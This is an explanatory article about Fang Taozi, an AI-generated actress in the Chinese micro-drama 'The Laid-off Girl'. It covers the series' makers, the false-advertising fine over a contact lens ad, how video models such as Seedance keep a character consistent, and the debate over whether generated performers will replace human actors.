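# Fang Taozi, the AI-generated actress whose series passed 250 million views in China

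## The series, the character and what happened to them

In August 2026, English-language news outlets reported that an AI actress in China had drawn 250 million views. The actress was Fang Taozi (方桃子), a fictional 20-year-old model and the lead of *The Laid-off Girl* (《被裁掉的女孩》), an online serial that a small company in Guangzhou generated with AI tools. The 250 million is the number of times the serial's episodes were played, so anyone who watched the whole first season added ten or more to the total. Fang herself had about 400,000 followers at the time. IBTimes UK's *AI Actress Gets 250M Views in China* attributes the views to the actress in its opening lines and to the series only further down, where it credits China News Service. Malay Mail (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post story, attributed them to the series from the start.

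The IBTimes UK headline also mentioned the fear that Fang "could replace human actors", and that fear turned a two-month-old phone serial into international news.

### Micro-dramas and generated performers

A micro-drama is a serial made for phones, usually in vertical format, with episodes of a few minutes at most. Some companies film live-action micro-dramas with human actors, and others generate them with AI. *The Laid-off Girl* came out on Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app for mainland China. Sixth Tone's *An AI Actress Sold Contact Lenses. China Isn’t Buying It* describes Douyin as the Chinese version of TikTok. Douyin users mostly scroll through a feed that the app chooses for them, where an episode appears among many other clips.

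*The Problem With Peach*, an article on Lingua Sinica, the China Media Project's site on Chinese-language media, puts the number of AI dramas that appeared in China in the first half of 2026 at more than 220,000. *12万部AI作品里，为何《被裁掉的女孩》跑出来了？* (陈, 2026), an interview with the series' director in the Guangzhou paper Southern Metropolis Daily, gives the figure as 122,000. On either count, hardly any of them found an audience as large as this series did.

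Fang, whom the press called an actress, is a generated performer, meaning a character who looks like a filmed person but is made with AI image, video and voice models, with no actor in front of a camera. A digital double is also made with AI models but copies a particular real person, with or without that person's permission. The streaming company iQIYI has set out to collect digital doubles by agreement. It announced that more than 100 artists had agreed to join the database of its AI platform, Nadou Pro, according to RADII's *Will an AI Actor Database Reshape China’s Film Industry?*, and its chief technology officer presented the database as a way to reduce the need for actors to be physically present.

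Virtual idols are older, and their makers don't pretend they are real. Hatsune Miku, a Japanese character with a synthesised singing voice, and the Chinese singer Luo Tianyi each have a fixed look and persona. Koetse writes in *Luo Tianyi and the Booming Virtual Idol Market in China* that such figures already appear on China's biggest television shows and on the covers of fashion magazines. Animated characters differ from all of these because viewers can plainly see that they are drawn or modelled, and a human actor usually supplies the voice.

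In *Rise of AI performers triggers concerns about human actors* (Li, 2026), the Beijing critic Shi Wenxue places Fang in a line that starts with Alvin and the Chipmunks in 1958 and runs through the virtual idols Miku and Luo Tianyi to Liu Yexi, a hyper-realistic digital human. The comparison fits Fang's social media presence. Lingua Sinica lists five Chinese virtual influencers who appeared between 2020 and 2022, including Liu Yexi. Another of the five, Ah Xi, already had pimples and slightly crooked teeth, so even the deliberate flaws in Fang's face have a precedent. Fang differs mainly in that she became famous as the lead of a continuing story, in which AI models generated her whole performance.

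### The plot and the title

The series tells a familiar story in which Fang leaves a small town to become a model in Shangnan (上南城), a fictional metropolis. The director first had Shanghai in mind, according to *方桃子替她活成了理想模样* (2026), a profile by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). When she asked her AI tool for "China's fashion capital" without naming a city, it generated Shanghai, and viewers later recognised the skyline. She made up a name for the city because she had never lived in Shanghai and doubted that she could portray it accurately.

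In the first episode Fang models more than a hundred outfits and is not paid. Fellow models who envy her looks crop her out of a group photograph. She loses a large cut of her earnings to commission, and a newcomer replaces her on a job. According to the Hong Kong newspaper am730, which gives the fullest summary of the later plot, Fang refuses to attach herself to a fashion director, turns down a rich heir who offers to keep her, builds up a social media account instead, and eventually takes part in Paris Fashion Week.

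Summaries of this kind make Fang seem purer than the series does. *对话AI短片《被裁掉的女孩》* (2026), a long interview with the director on 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, describes her early attempts to get ahead by pouring tea for influencers and flirting with a man who has money and connections, in the hope of a bigger stage. She comes to see where this leads but doesn't break it off cleanly, because the benefits are real. The director called this phase "too normal" for someone so young, and said the screen time should go to how a person reflects after letting others draw her in. Fang eventually makes the refusals described in the press summaries.

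The series was unusually realistic. Most earlier AI micro-dramas were fantasies of revenge, rebirth and time travel for male viewers, according to *AI艺人正在抢真人的饭碗，《被裁掉的女孩》只是一个开始* (邵, 2026), published on the website of Guangzhou's Yangcheng Evening News. Women made up 78% of the series' audience, and its core viewers were aged 18 to 35. 邵's explanation is that the cropped photograph touched a common fear of being overlooked and replaceable at work.

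The title depends on that photograph. Its verb, 裁, means to cut, as with cloth or paper. 裁掉 can describe cropping a person out of a picture, and it is also an everyday term for laying someone off. A Chinese reader understands that the girl disappears from a photograph and also recognizes the language of layoffs. English has no equally natural verb for both. The usual translations are *The Laid-off Girl* and *The Girl Who Was Laid Off*, and Li has *The Girl Who Was Fired*. All of them lose the photograph and lead an English reader to expect a story about an office worker who loses her job. *The Girl Who Got Cut*, used in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report, comes closer. The director chose the title only after she had written three episodes. 邵 turned the pun against her, remarking that generated artists were "cutting" human actors.

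### The makers

The director, who writes under the pen name Feifeifei (菲菲飞), modelled from the age of 20 to 27 and appeared on the covers of fashion magazines such as *ViVi*, until her clients stopped booking her. She told 陈 that when she tried to write a CV, nothing from those seven years counted as experience for another job. The hundred outfits in the first episode come from that time. One summer afternoon she modelled autumn and winter clothes without a drink of water, not knowing she could ask for a break, and earned 400 yuan (about US$60).

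Lingua Sinica identifies Feifeifei as Fang Fei (方菲), so the heroine shares her creator's surname. The heroine's practical friend in the series is called Fei. Fang Fei had some success as a model in Beijing but felt outclassed there, and left for a more modest living in Guangzhou. She described the fictional Fang to 澎湃新闻 as a "what if", the girl who stays in the fashion world and holds her ground. She is 37, and admits it is "a bit dreamlike" to give a 20-year-old the judgement of a woman her age.

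The director and her husband, Chen Qian, began making short videos for Douyin in 2018, in a studio so dark and cramped that their first employee suspected a pyramid scheme. For eight years they filmed real people, mainly for advertisers, and their accounts gathered more than ten million followers. In March 2026, on a trip to South Korea, she saw *Paper Phone* (《纸手机》), an AI short about a small boy who saves up for a paper phone, the kind that mourners burn as an offering, because he wants to call his dead grandmother. She rang Chen and told him to hire someone who could work with AI, though neither of them yet knew what the tools were called. Their first AI short, *A Huang* (《阿黄》), came out on 1 May and drew a million likes. Fang's official birthday is 1 April, the day the director generated her face, and she had a part in a second short, *Link*, before she had her own series.

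Guangzhou Wode Film and Television Culture Media produces the series. Some reports call the company My Film, because *wode* means "my". Lingua Sinica found that it was founded in 2019 and that Fang Fei owns 75% of it. Guangzhou Thirteen Culture Communication owns the other 25%. It is a multi-channel network, a firm that manages online creators and sells advertisers access to their audiences. After the platforms take their share, Fang Taozi's earnings go to Guangzhou Wode and its two shareholders.

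Accounts of the team's size differ. HK01's *AI女星方桃子30天狂吸粉40萬 「60秒廣告開價25萬」身價碾壓真人* gives a total of three people. 陈 also gives three, but only as the core team for the first six episodes. Feifeifei wrote, directed and edited, one colleague generated the video, and another designed the characters' looks. In the 华侨网 interview, a fourth person joins for the seventh episode, and up to eight people work on the second season. "Three" and "fewer than ten" can therefore both be right for different months.

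Reports disagree on the length of the first season. HK01 counted 11 episodes of about two minutes and am730 counted 12, while 澎湃新闻 wrote of ten-odd episodes totaling more than 70 minutes. HK01's figures add up to only about 22 minutes, so either the episodes were much longer than HK01 reported or the larger total includes material from outside the first season. Episodes in the second season run past ten minutes each, which is long for a micro-drama.

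### Fang, Zhou and their accounts

The team runs a separate Douyin account in Fang's name and writes it as if she were alive. Its videos show her making sandwiches, buying flowers, playing with a cat and exercising. Malay Mail reported that by 9 August the account had 43 videos, some showing Fang at fashion events in Paris, with a combined 28 million likes. In the comments, viewers tell her to live well on their behalf.

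Zhou Yiheng (周以衡), the male lead and Fang's boyfriend in the story, also has an account. The team filled his page with soft toys and has him court Fang in public, according to *《被裁掉的女孩》︱AI短剧播放量破2亿 虚拟女主「方桃子」社媒吸粉35.5万* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao (星島頭條). The two characters reply to each other under their posts, and fans follow their romance much as they would a real celebrity couple's. Fang's assistant in the series, Mimi, has an account with about 20,000 followers.

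Feifeifei thinks of Fang's videos as "after-sales service", or as bonus episodes. Viewers had complained that one character, Lin Yu, never paid back some money, and the complaint became a running joke, so the team made a clip in which he repays it. Most of the team are young women who would like to get up early, run and cook a proper breakfast but, according to the director, don't manage it, so they gave Fang that healthy routine.

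It isn't quite clear whether the account belongs to an actress or to the character she plays. Feifeifei told 陈 in September that she did not want Fang to come across as an actor, because that would split her in two. "Taozi is Taozi," she said. A month earlier, in the 澎湃新闻 profile, she had compared the account to a human performer's and hoped that Fang would build up a body of work as human actors do. Sixth Tone also found supposed behind-the-scenes footage on the account, which makes sense only if Fang works on a film set. The English headlines call her an "AI actress", though the team had left the question open.

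### June to November 2026

- 12 June: The company released *The Laid-off Girl* on Douyin.

- 14 June: The first video appeared on Fang's own account, a date that HK01's *AI演員方桃子接美瞳廣告惹議* and Kazinform's *В Китае набирает популярность цифровая актриса* both give. Kazinform, the Kazakh news agency, presents the account as a way to ride the success of the series. Two days after the premiere seems too early for that, and the team probably had the account in mind from the start.

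- 22 July: A topic with the title "two AI actors are hotter than the mainland's would-be stars" reached the trending list of Weibo, China's main microblogging platform. Sing Tao covered the series in Hong Kong the next day. By then viewers were also arguing over whether Fang looked too much like the Japanese actress Nana Komatsu, which Feifeifei denied.

- 25 July: Feifeifei published a poster to mark 200 million plays and promised a second season before the end of the summer.

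- 31 July: Fang's account carried its first advertisement, for coloured contact lenses.

- 1 August: The second season began, to a cooler reception. In it Fang takes in a relative she barely knows and pays 50,000 yuan on that relative's behalf.

- 5 to 9 August: The story spread in English. China News Service's English wire opened with the price of an advertisement, in a report by Yang and Zhang (2026), in *AI-generated drama star lists ad rates of up to 258,000 yuan*. Li's article on the worries of human actors followed on 6 August and Malay Mail's on 9 August.

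- 7 August: By this date searches no longer turned up the contact lens videos, according to City News Service's *AI Actor's Operator Fined Over False Contact Lens Advertising*. Viewers had objected that a character without eyes cannot wear lenses. The market regulator of Guangzhou's Panyu District opened an investigation on 11 August.

- Late August: Fang appeared on a cover of the Chinese fashion magazine *COSMO*, and the magazine closed the comments on its official account as the argument grew, as reported in 封面新闻's *导演回应方桃子登杂志封面* (2026). Feifeifei cheered her character on in public and said that she had turned down many other commercial offers.

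- September: The company said that it had suspended commercial partnerships to concentrate on making content, according to Global Times' *AI virtual influencer's operator fined nearly $10,000 for false advertising in Guangdong*. At the start of the month 陈 put the total for the series at 450 million plays across all platforms.

- 13 November: The Panyu regulator fined the company 68,288 yuan (about US$10,000) for false advertising and for promoting a medical device without prior approval. Báo Mới gives this date. Most Chinese and English coverage began on Monday 16 November, and some later reports treat that as the day of the fine.

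- 17 to 20 November: Fang's account had about 556,000 followers and had begun to lose them, according to 世界新聞網's *沒有眼球也能戴隱形眼鏡？*, from the Chinese-language World Journal. The team put the affair down to its lack of commercial experience, and its pause in advertising work was still in place, according to Báo Mới's *Công ty đứng sau ngôi sao phim ngắn AI Trung Quốc*.

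## How a small team generates an actress

A generated micro-drama goes through most of the same stages as a filmed one. Someone writes a script, picks a face for the lead, plans the shots and edits them together. Instead of filming the shots, a person types a description of a few seconds of action (the prompt) and attaches pictures of the characters, and a video-generation model produces a clip. Usually the clip isn't good enough and the person tries again.

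The makers of *The Laid-off Girl* worked on LibTV, a Chinese platform that gathers AI image and video tools in one workspace. Both 电商在线's *播放量超2亿，吸粉几十万，第一代AI明星出现了？* (2026) and DoNews' *2亿爆款给到“夯”，LibTV捧出AI紫薇星《被裁掉的女孩》碾压暑期档*, a column that promotes LibTV, name the platform, but neither names the video model used for the clips. Seedance, ByteDance's family of video models, is a reasonable guess for *The Laid-off Girl* because other successful Chinese AI shorts of that summer relied on it. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that three people made the monster thriller *The Inverse Zone* with Seedance 2.0 and 2.5. *AI-generated Chinese short film goes viral* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the creator of a 26-minute animated film about monsters combined Seedance 2.5 with OpenAI's GPT Image and the Chinese image and video tool Jimeng.

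### Script, face and skin

Feifeifei writes her own scripts, but other studios use language models to help write theirs. Sun Wei, who runs an AI film studio of about 30 people in Shenzhen, told the L.A. Times that an idea often begins as a short paragraph. Her team expands it with ChatGPT, Kimi or DeepSeek, and a screenwriter revises the result.

Feifeifei created Fang's face before Fang had a story. While working on the short *Link*, she generated three young women, liked one of them and named her on the spot. She told 澎湃新闻 that she avoids prompts such as "a beautiful girl in her twenties". She asked for phoenix eyes, fan-shaped double eyelids, eyes not too far apart and one-quarter Mongolian ancestry, which she thinks gives a face something wild. She then used photo-editing software to add freckles and red pores and adjust the eyes and nose. When the script for *The Laid-off Girl* was ready,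 she considered three faces for the lead and chose Fang.

One portrait isn't enough for a series, because a model given only a front view has no reference for the profile. The team therefore built a set of images showing Fang from several angles and in several moods. According to DoNews, the set fixed how she looks when she smiles, feels wronged or says nothing, and helped keep her face consistent whether she was bare-faced on her way to work or in heavy make-up on a runway. The team could also check her angry expression in a still before paying to generate it as video. Sun's studio gets its expressions from the actor Chen Yilong, who licensed his face to her. He looks neutral, angry or surprised for the camera on request, so the result is a digital double.

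Fang's skin took separate work. Viewers of earlier AI dramas had complained of an "AI face" with plastic-looking skin and a mask-like expression, according to 电商在线. Sun blames the training data for the flawless skin and very symmetrical features of most generated performers. ByteDance's engineers also filtered clips of low aesthetic quality out of the training data for an earlier version of Seedance, which may have the same effect on faces. Feifeifei's team used a skin texture control on LibTV to keep Fang's pores, acne marks and the lines between her nose and mouth. By late July, some viewers found her more realistic than human actors whose skin had been smoothed in post-production, 星島頭條 reported.

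Clothes and objects needed the same decisions. Feifeifei considered whether each outfit, phone case and manicure suited Fang's position in the fashion world at that point in the story. The model can draw any of them, but it has no record of the stage of Fang's career unless someone writes it into the prompt.

### Planning the shot

It is hard to describe in words where four people stand in a room, so LibTV offers what it calls a 3D director's desk, a simple virtual set where the user drags plain mannequins and blocks into place, plots their movements and positions the camera. A separate tool changes the direction, brightness and colour temperature of the light in an existing picture. The user sets the composition this way, and the video model adds faces, fabric and movement.

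The platform also keeps approved characters, costumes and sets in a shared library, so the twelfth episode and the daily videos on Fang's account start from the same pictures as the first episode. DoNews, in an advertiser's description, says these tools let the team rehearse shots instead of relying on luck. But a month later, Feifeifei told Chen that a single shot could still take dozens of attempts, sometimes more than a hundred.

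### From noise to moving pictures

ByteDance has not disclosed the architecture of Seedance 2.0, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, but its engineers described the previous generation in *Seedance 1.0* (2025). Most current video models work in a similar way.

Raw video contains far too many numbers to work on directly, so a network called an autoencoder first compresses it. Each patch of 16 by 16 pixels across four successive frames holds 16 × 16 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, which the autoencoder replaces with 48 numbers. The result is a grid 64 times smaller than the original clip, which the second half of the autoencoder can turn back into pixels. A pore is usually much smaller than one patch, so fine skin detail depends heavily on how well that second half rebuilds it.

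To train the main network, engineers add random noise to compressed clips and adjust the network until it can estimate the noise. To make a new clip, the program fills a grid with pure noise, and the network removes some of it on each pass until a clean clip remains. Each attempt normally starts from different noise, so the same prompt produces different clips.

The prompt guides every pass. A language model first rewrites it as a long, detailed caption to match the captions on the training clips, and a text encoder converts that caption into numbers. The network is a transformer, so it uses an operation called attention to calculate how much each part of its input should influence every other part. In Seedance 1.0, some layers relate the patches within one frame to each other and to the text. Other layers relate patches across frames, which keeps a nose the same shape while the head turns.

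The program takes in pictures in a similar way. A user of Seedance 1.0 can supply the opening frame. The program compresses this frame and places it alongside the noisy grid, with a mask of ones and zeros marking which frames are given, and the network generates the rest to match. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, according to *Seedance 2.0* (2026). The images needn't be frames of the finished clip, so a studio portrait of Fang can guide a shot of her crossing a street in Paris.

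Seedance 1.0 first generates video at 480p. A second model then enlarges it to 720p or 1080p and adds texture. Both steps together took 41.4 seconds for a five-second 1080p clip on one Nvidia L20 chip.

### Why the face changes between clips

Within a clip, the layers that link frames keep the face consistent, but each new clip starts from fresh noise and carries over only what the user supplies again. A prompt can describe thousands of possible faces. Reference images narrow the choice a great deal, but there are only a handful of them, and the next shot will need Fang at an angle, in a light or halfway through a word that none of them shows. The network fills in the missing details with whatever its training makes likely, which might give her a slightly wider jaw. Viewers wouldn't notice that within a single clip, but they see it when one clip cuts to the next.

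Sometimes the references cause the mistake. *MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes "identity splitting", in which a model treats several views of one person as several people and puts them all in the scene.

*CineDance* (2026) surveys several ways researchers have tried to connect clips. Some systems generate several shots in one pass and use masks to keep them distinct. Others generate video in sequence, each part following from the last, or make a set of still keyframes first and then fill in the movement between them. Seedance 1.0 already allows several shots in one generation, each with its own caption. But this helps only within a clip, and Seedance 2.0 clips last at most 15 seconds, so consistency over a season depends mostly on the reference pictures.

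Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, giving each one three reference views per task and scoring the resulting clips, most of which ran for ten seconds. Software compared the people, objects and scenes in each clip with the references and marked down any that looked pasted in. A language model graded each clip out of five for how much detail survived and, separately, for how physically plausible the bodies were. Higher scores are better in every column.

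| Model | Likeness to references | Detail kept | Plausible bodies | Lip sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.610 | 4.85 | 3.95 | 3.17 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.616 | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.86 |
| Gemini-Omni | 0.597 | 4.44 | 3.91 | 4.53 |
| HappyHouse 1.1 | 0.595 | 4.85 | 3.49 | 3.10 |
| Wan2.1-VACE (open-source) | 0.520 | 3.48 | 3.09 | no sound |

The commercial models performed similarly, and all preserved detail better than they drew bodies. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 ranked first overall. Several of the researchers work on the team behind Kling, a rival product, which makes this ranking more credible than ByteDance's own. Consistency fell as scenes included more people and objects. The models differed more in how well they followed instructions about actions and clothing than about the setting, which matters for a series about a fashion model.

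Seedance 2.0, the best model in ByteDance's own comparison, averaged 3.03 out of 5 for matching its references, against 2.37 for Kling 3.0. It scored 3.18, slightly above the middle of the scale, when the task was to reproduce a subject from images. When the evaluators supplied both a picture and a voice recording, which is roughly what a recurring character needs, its score dropped to 2.37, below the middle of the scale.

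### Choosing, and how many attempts it takes

Chinese creators call the next stage 抽卡, "drawing cards", after the random prizes in mobile games. The model generates clips and a person decides which to keep. Feifeifei says a one-line prompt can produce something very good while a long, careful one fails, and that anyone serious about the work has to review the results and ask why.

Sun's figures allow a worked example. Her studio generates 15 seconds at a time and needs at least ten attempts for a satisfactory clip. For a two-minute episode:

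- 120 seconds ÷ 15 seconds = 8 clips
- 8 clips × 10 attempts = 80 generations
- 80 generations × 15 seconds = 20 minutes of footage, of which 18 go to waste

Seedance 2.0 can produce usable clips most of the time and still leave a demanding studio making ten attempts for each clip it keeps. When the model animated a still image, evaluators at ByteDance, which makes it, gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87% of clips for movement, 89% for following the prompt and 91% for preserving the original picture. If these qualities varied independently, about 71% of clips would score at least 3 on all three. But a director wants better than a 3, and only 44%, 47% and 39% of clips reached 4. Multiplying those gives 8%, or one clip in twelve. That estimate is too low, since a clip that moves well probably follows its prompt too.

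According to Feifeifei, each episode of *The Laid-off Girl* took three to five days at first and later one day. Eighty generations over three or four days is 20 to 27 a day. At the speed of Seedance 1.0, all 80 would take no more than three hours to compute. If episodes really ran for two minutes, the team spent nearly all its time on something other than waiting for clips to generate.

The episodes probably ran about six minutes each, since DoNews counts more than 70 minutes over 12 episodes. An episode of that length would need 24 clips and, at ten attempts per clip, 240 generations. One person was in charge of generation, and at three or four days per episode, that person would have run 60 to 80 generations a day. Once the team needed only a day per episode, they would have had to start a generation every two and a half minutes for ten hours. This is possible because several clips can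 be generated at once, but it leaves little time to study each result.

A hundred attempts per clip would have meant 2,400 generations per episode, so that figure must describe the hardest shots. The computing bill gives a rough check. Feifeifei put it at 十几万 yuan for the first season, or about 110,000 to 190,000 yuan (US$16,000 to US$28,000). One reseller outside China charged US$0.30 per second of Seedance 2.0 video. At that price, the money would buy 13 to 22 seconds of footage for each second of a 70-minute season, which is not far from Sun's minimum of ten attempts. The team may have used another model or paid less, which would have allowed more attempts.

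### Voice, lips and the edit

Seedance 2.0 generates sound and picture together, including the character's words and mouth movements, whereas older systems made silent video and added speech afterwards. The user writes the line, names the language or dialect, and can attach a recording of the voice to imitate. For conversation in Chinese, ByteDance's evaluators rated the sound 3.92 out of 5 and its match with the picture 3.42.

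ByteDance acknowledges that scenes with several speakers still produce lip-sync errors, and Zhang and colleagues also found speech from characters whose lips did not move. Google's Gemini-Omni did much better on their lip-sync test, though they warn that the test favours a steady face turned to the camera and can penalise natural head movement. The three core jobs that Chen describes on Fang's team don't include a voice actor or sound engineer, so software probably supplied the voices. Similarly, AI produced the images and basic voices for *The Inverse Zone*, while people handled the script, character development, cinematography and post-production.

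The editor chooses the good seconds from each clip and can cut away just before a face begins to change. The editor also has to match the colour, which usually differs between separately generated clips. *Seedance 2.0* lists colour consistency among the model's problems when it continues an existing video. The editor then runs music and background sound across the cuts. These techniques aren't specific to AI, and Feifeifei had learned most of them from filming real people.

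### What the newest models still get wrong

In May 2026 the Shanghai producer Wang Jingyi had no live-action micro-drama to work on, and her company asked her to check two AI ones. She told Xinmin Weekly that she wanted to pause every second to correct something. The characters and the space were both unstable. Characters kept turning into recognisable stars, and a person standing close by could be far away a second later.

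ByteDance has since released a stronger model. It announced Seedance 2.5 on 23 June, eleven days after Fang's series began, with clips of up to 30 seconds in 4K resolution and as many as 50 reference inputs, according to Creative Collaboration's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model* (2026). A six-minute episode would then need 12 clips instead of 24, with 11 joins at which the face can change instead of 23. More references also mean the network has fewer angles to generate without one. The saving in labour is less certain, because one fault can spoil a clip and a longer clip has more room for faults. If only one 15-second clip in ten is good enough, a model of the same quality would produce a good 30-second clip far less often, so the longer format saves labour only if the model also makes fewer mistakes per second.

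Spatial consistency remains a weakness even in Seedance 2.5. *Coda-DaVinci* (2026), published in November, compares the model with a system that first builds a 3D scene and reuses it for every clip. In 29 sequences of 25 to 90 seconds, made clip by clip with the end of each guiding the next, the 3D system gave better overall structure and produced more of the requested events. It also kept the scene more consistent in 50 further tests, in which each instruction changed something in the scene. Seedance 2.5 on its own had steadier transitions between clips and kept closer to the setting in the prompt. A small studio that wants the strengths of both still has to combine them by hand.

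The evidence on how well AI renders light is one experienced director's opinion. Lu Beike, who made the television serial *Three-Body*, tried to generate sunlight passing through double-paned Gothic windows and rays reflected from water onto a rock. He told the L.A. Times that the AI failed badly and that it also struggles to give a clear sense of depth. He judges it by the standards of big-budget television. A phone serial set in rented flats, photo studios and parties seldom needs such shots, which may be part of why Fang looks convincing in hers.

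The character's drift towards real actors' features may be the hardest fault to remove. Sun's team designed her without reference to any celebrity, but once the video model animated the pictures, she began to pick up a real actor's nose, mouth or gaze. Her Tang dynasty city likewise took on elements of the 2019 serial *The Longest Day in Chang'an*. The model probably fills gaps with well-known faces and sets, which presumably recur throughout its training footage. ByteDance's editing app CapCut blocks users from uploading pictures of real faces, which hinders deliberate copying but can't stop a resemblance that first appears in the output. Someone has to notice the resemblance and discard the clip, or it can become a legal problem. Sun licenses real faces partly to avoid accidentally using one without permission.

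Many viewers saw more traces of AI in the second season of *The Laid-off Girl* than before and found the characters' expressions less lively, HK01 reported, even though the team was larger by then and Seedance 2.5 was on the market. Other viewers had already found Fang's face uncanny, or thought it looked like a blend of several celebrities, according to 琅琅悅讀's *從模特兒、女團到影后，這3部爆紅AI短劇你追了嗎？*. A ten-minute second-season episode needs 40 clips of 15 seconds, or 400 generations at Sun's rate of ten per clip. If the team made each episode in a single day, as its later pace suggests, it had much less time per clip to reject a bad face.

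## The case that generated performers will replace human actors

The day after Feifeifei published her poster for 200 million plays, 邵 wrote in the Yangcheng Evening News that AI artists were taking human performers' jobs, and that *The Laid-off Girl* was only the beginning. Actors and producers had been saying much the same since the spring, when work ran short in Hengdian, the film studio town in Zhejiang province where many extras and micro-drama actors live. Few of them set out the whole argument in one place, but their reasons fit together:

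1. In cheap drama made in large volumes, viewers care mainly about the plot.
2. Generated performers are now good enough for that kind of drama.
3. They cost less than human actors, a director can revise their performance by changing a prompt, and they bring no schedules or scandals.
4. Producers choose whatever is cheaper.
5. Cheap drama is where many actors earn their living and learn their trade.

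### Why cheap drama comes first

Li Xiaolong, a young actor who studies at the Shanghai Theatre Academy, says in China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) that people who watch AI short dramas may be following mainly the plot. A generated performer may therefore be good enough, he says, if her expressions and actions fit the story. On this view, she can act less well than a human as long as viewers keep watching.

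People watch micro-dramas over breakfast and on the way to work. The L.A. Times' *Hollywood fears an AI future. China is already living it* (2026) compares them to a snack and says they don't need the acting of a feature film. Chen Yilong, who licensed his face to Sun's studio after two decades as an actor, said, "If you can't beat it, join it." He thinks many people no longer have time for films or television serials and have moved to shorter videos. If he is right, audiences are moving towards a format in which acting matters less.

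Generated extras have to meet an even lower standard. In *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026), the Hengdian actress Dai Zongqi says that nobody really looks at the faces of background actors and that one person does as well as another. The director Yi Xiaoxing considers extras the clearest example of a change that has already happened. *AI Is Reshaping Film Production, Replacing Extras and Slashing Costs* (Liu, 2026) reports that a film might once have needed from 1,000 to more than 10,000 of them.

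*基层演员，AI刀下第一鬼* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) makes a more general version of the argument. It separates acting that depends on life experience, layered emotion and improvisation from standardised labour that can be broken down, described and repeated, and it places most rank-and-file performers in the second group. A director who can describe a performance in a sentence can type that sentence into a video model. Micro-dramas are full of such parts. Tiền Phong's *Mối đe dọa bóp nghẹt đường sống của diễn viên*, a Vietnamese report that draws on the Chinese portal Sina, gives the example of the domineering company boss, a type that AI can easily copy, down to his expressions and lines.

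### What a producer gains

A generated micro-drama can cost less than half as much as a filmed one, by Tang's figures. The Ankler, a Hollywood trade publication, points out that AI is taking over the whole production as well as the acting. Actors therefore can't save their jobs by accepting lower pay. Yang, an actress who became a producer in March, told Tang that her company budgets only 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for the entire cast on some live-action projects. Even if those actors worked for nothing, she would still have to pay for a crew, equipment and somewhere to film.

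Generated performers also give producers more control. To change a scene after the shoot, a live-action producer has to bring back the actors and crew. Li Xiaolong notes that an AI producer can adjust the prompt instead. The new clip may take many attempts, as it did for Feifeifei's team, but the producer doesn't have to schedule anyone to perform or film it. Lin Yu could repay his debt in a bonus clip without an actor returning to play him.

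邵 adds that generated artists have open schedules and clear owners, and carry no risk of 塌房 ("the house collapses"), fans' term for a scandal that ruins a star. Li says such performers don't age and that their makers can adapt them to different audiences. The critic Shi Wenxue thinks viewers also have reason to welcome generated performers, because many are tired of scripted fan service and fragile celebrity personas.

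Generated performers save money on crew and sets, which threatens actors at every level. Their freedom from scandal matters mainly for lead roles, because a lead's disgrace can ruin a series. This gives producers a reason to replace even a lead actor whose fee they can afford.

"Why would a producer bother with real actors," Yang asked, when AI costs so little and might make a large profit. The actor Xu Peng had filmed nearly ten micro-dramas between July 2025 and the Spring Festival, and one company had told him to expect two more. When no call came in March, he asked around and learned that the company had laid off staff, cut more than half of its live-action projects and moved several scripts to AI, Xinmin Weekly reported.

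Ji Xian, who runs a production company in Hangzhou, began using AI for storyboards in 2023 and decided at the end of 2024 to move entirely to AI drama. He said in 世界新聞網's *曾每月拍片29天 「霸總爹」被AI演員甩下車* that actors used to be necessary, but platforms now look only at the content.

### The defence that Fang seemed to remove

Until the summer of 2026, human actors seemed safest from replacement in realistic drama. In April, experts quoted by Jiang (2026), in *AI database to create actors' digital doubles fuels online debate*, said that AI might suit only certain genres, such as science fiction and historical drama. AI saves the most money in these genres because spaceships and palaces are expensive to build, and viewers have no real immortals to compare with the ones on screen. Stories about work and rent are cheaper to film, and viewers can compare the characters with people they know.

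Actors could also rely on their popularity. Viewers follow an actor from one series to the next, so a producer who wants those viewers has to hire that actor. Li Xiaolong says work has become harder to find for actors without a strong personal following, which suggests a following still offered some protection. 邵 calls this personal appeal a "moat" that people thought AI could hardly cross, and writes that Fang and Zhou are now breaking down that protection.

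A Chinese company, Yaoke Media, created two generated performers, Qin Lingyue and Lin Xiyan, and cast them in a supernatural mystery about ancient bronzes. It also gave them accounts full of everyday posts, much as Feifeifei's team later did for Fang. Hardly anyone responded, according to AI价值官 (2026), in *AI明星粉丝快40万了，真人明星要交出饭碗吗？*. The columnist argues that viewers saw nothing of their own lives in the mystery, so the posts looked like a company talking to itself.

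Fang's viewers had already had bad days at work similar to hers before they watched her. Some went on to copy her make-up and hair, which the columnist describes as the first time people had imitated AI instead of the reverse. The columnist thinks human actors will survive, so this account of Fang's appeal isn't an attempt to prove that they will be replaced.

Fang thus appeared to defeat both replies, with a realistic story and a personal following. NOWnews reported in *影／AI界「小松菜奈」爆紅！討論量破8億圈33萬粉 流量碾壓真人* that by late July some in the industry believed human performers were no longer the only ones who could work hard to please fans. Unlike a human star with a following, Fang cannot ask for more money or leave for a rival, and her company keeps the audience she attracts.

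But Fang is one performer, and the argument holds only if other companies can repeat her success. Yang doubts that they can. She told Tang that plenty of AI dramas now match *The Laid-off Girl* in quality, but none has had the same attention. Despite the headline's certainty, Shao left open whether fans would ever spend on a generated artist as they do on human idols.

### Three claims that people run together

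"AI will replace actors" can mean that some roles will disappear, that most working actors will lose their livelihoods, or that the profession will end. Someone can accept the mildest claim and reject the others, because each stronger claim depends on more premises.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Some roles disappear | Premises 1 to 4, for those roles only |
| Most working actors lose their living | Premises 1 to 4 for nearly all cheap drama; most actors depend on cheap drama for their income; they can't find comparable work elsewhere |
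| The profession ends | Generated performers become good enough for every kind of drama and producers use them there too, or the loss of small parts leaves no way to train new actors |

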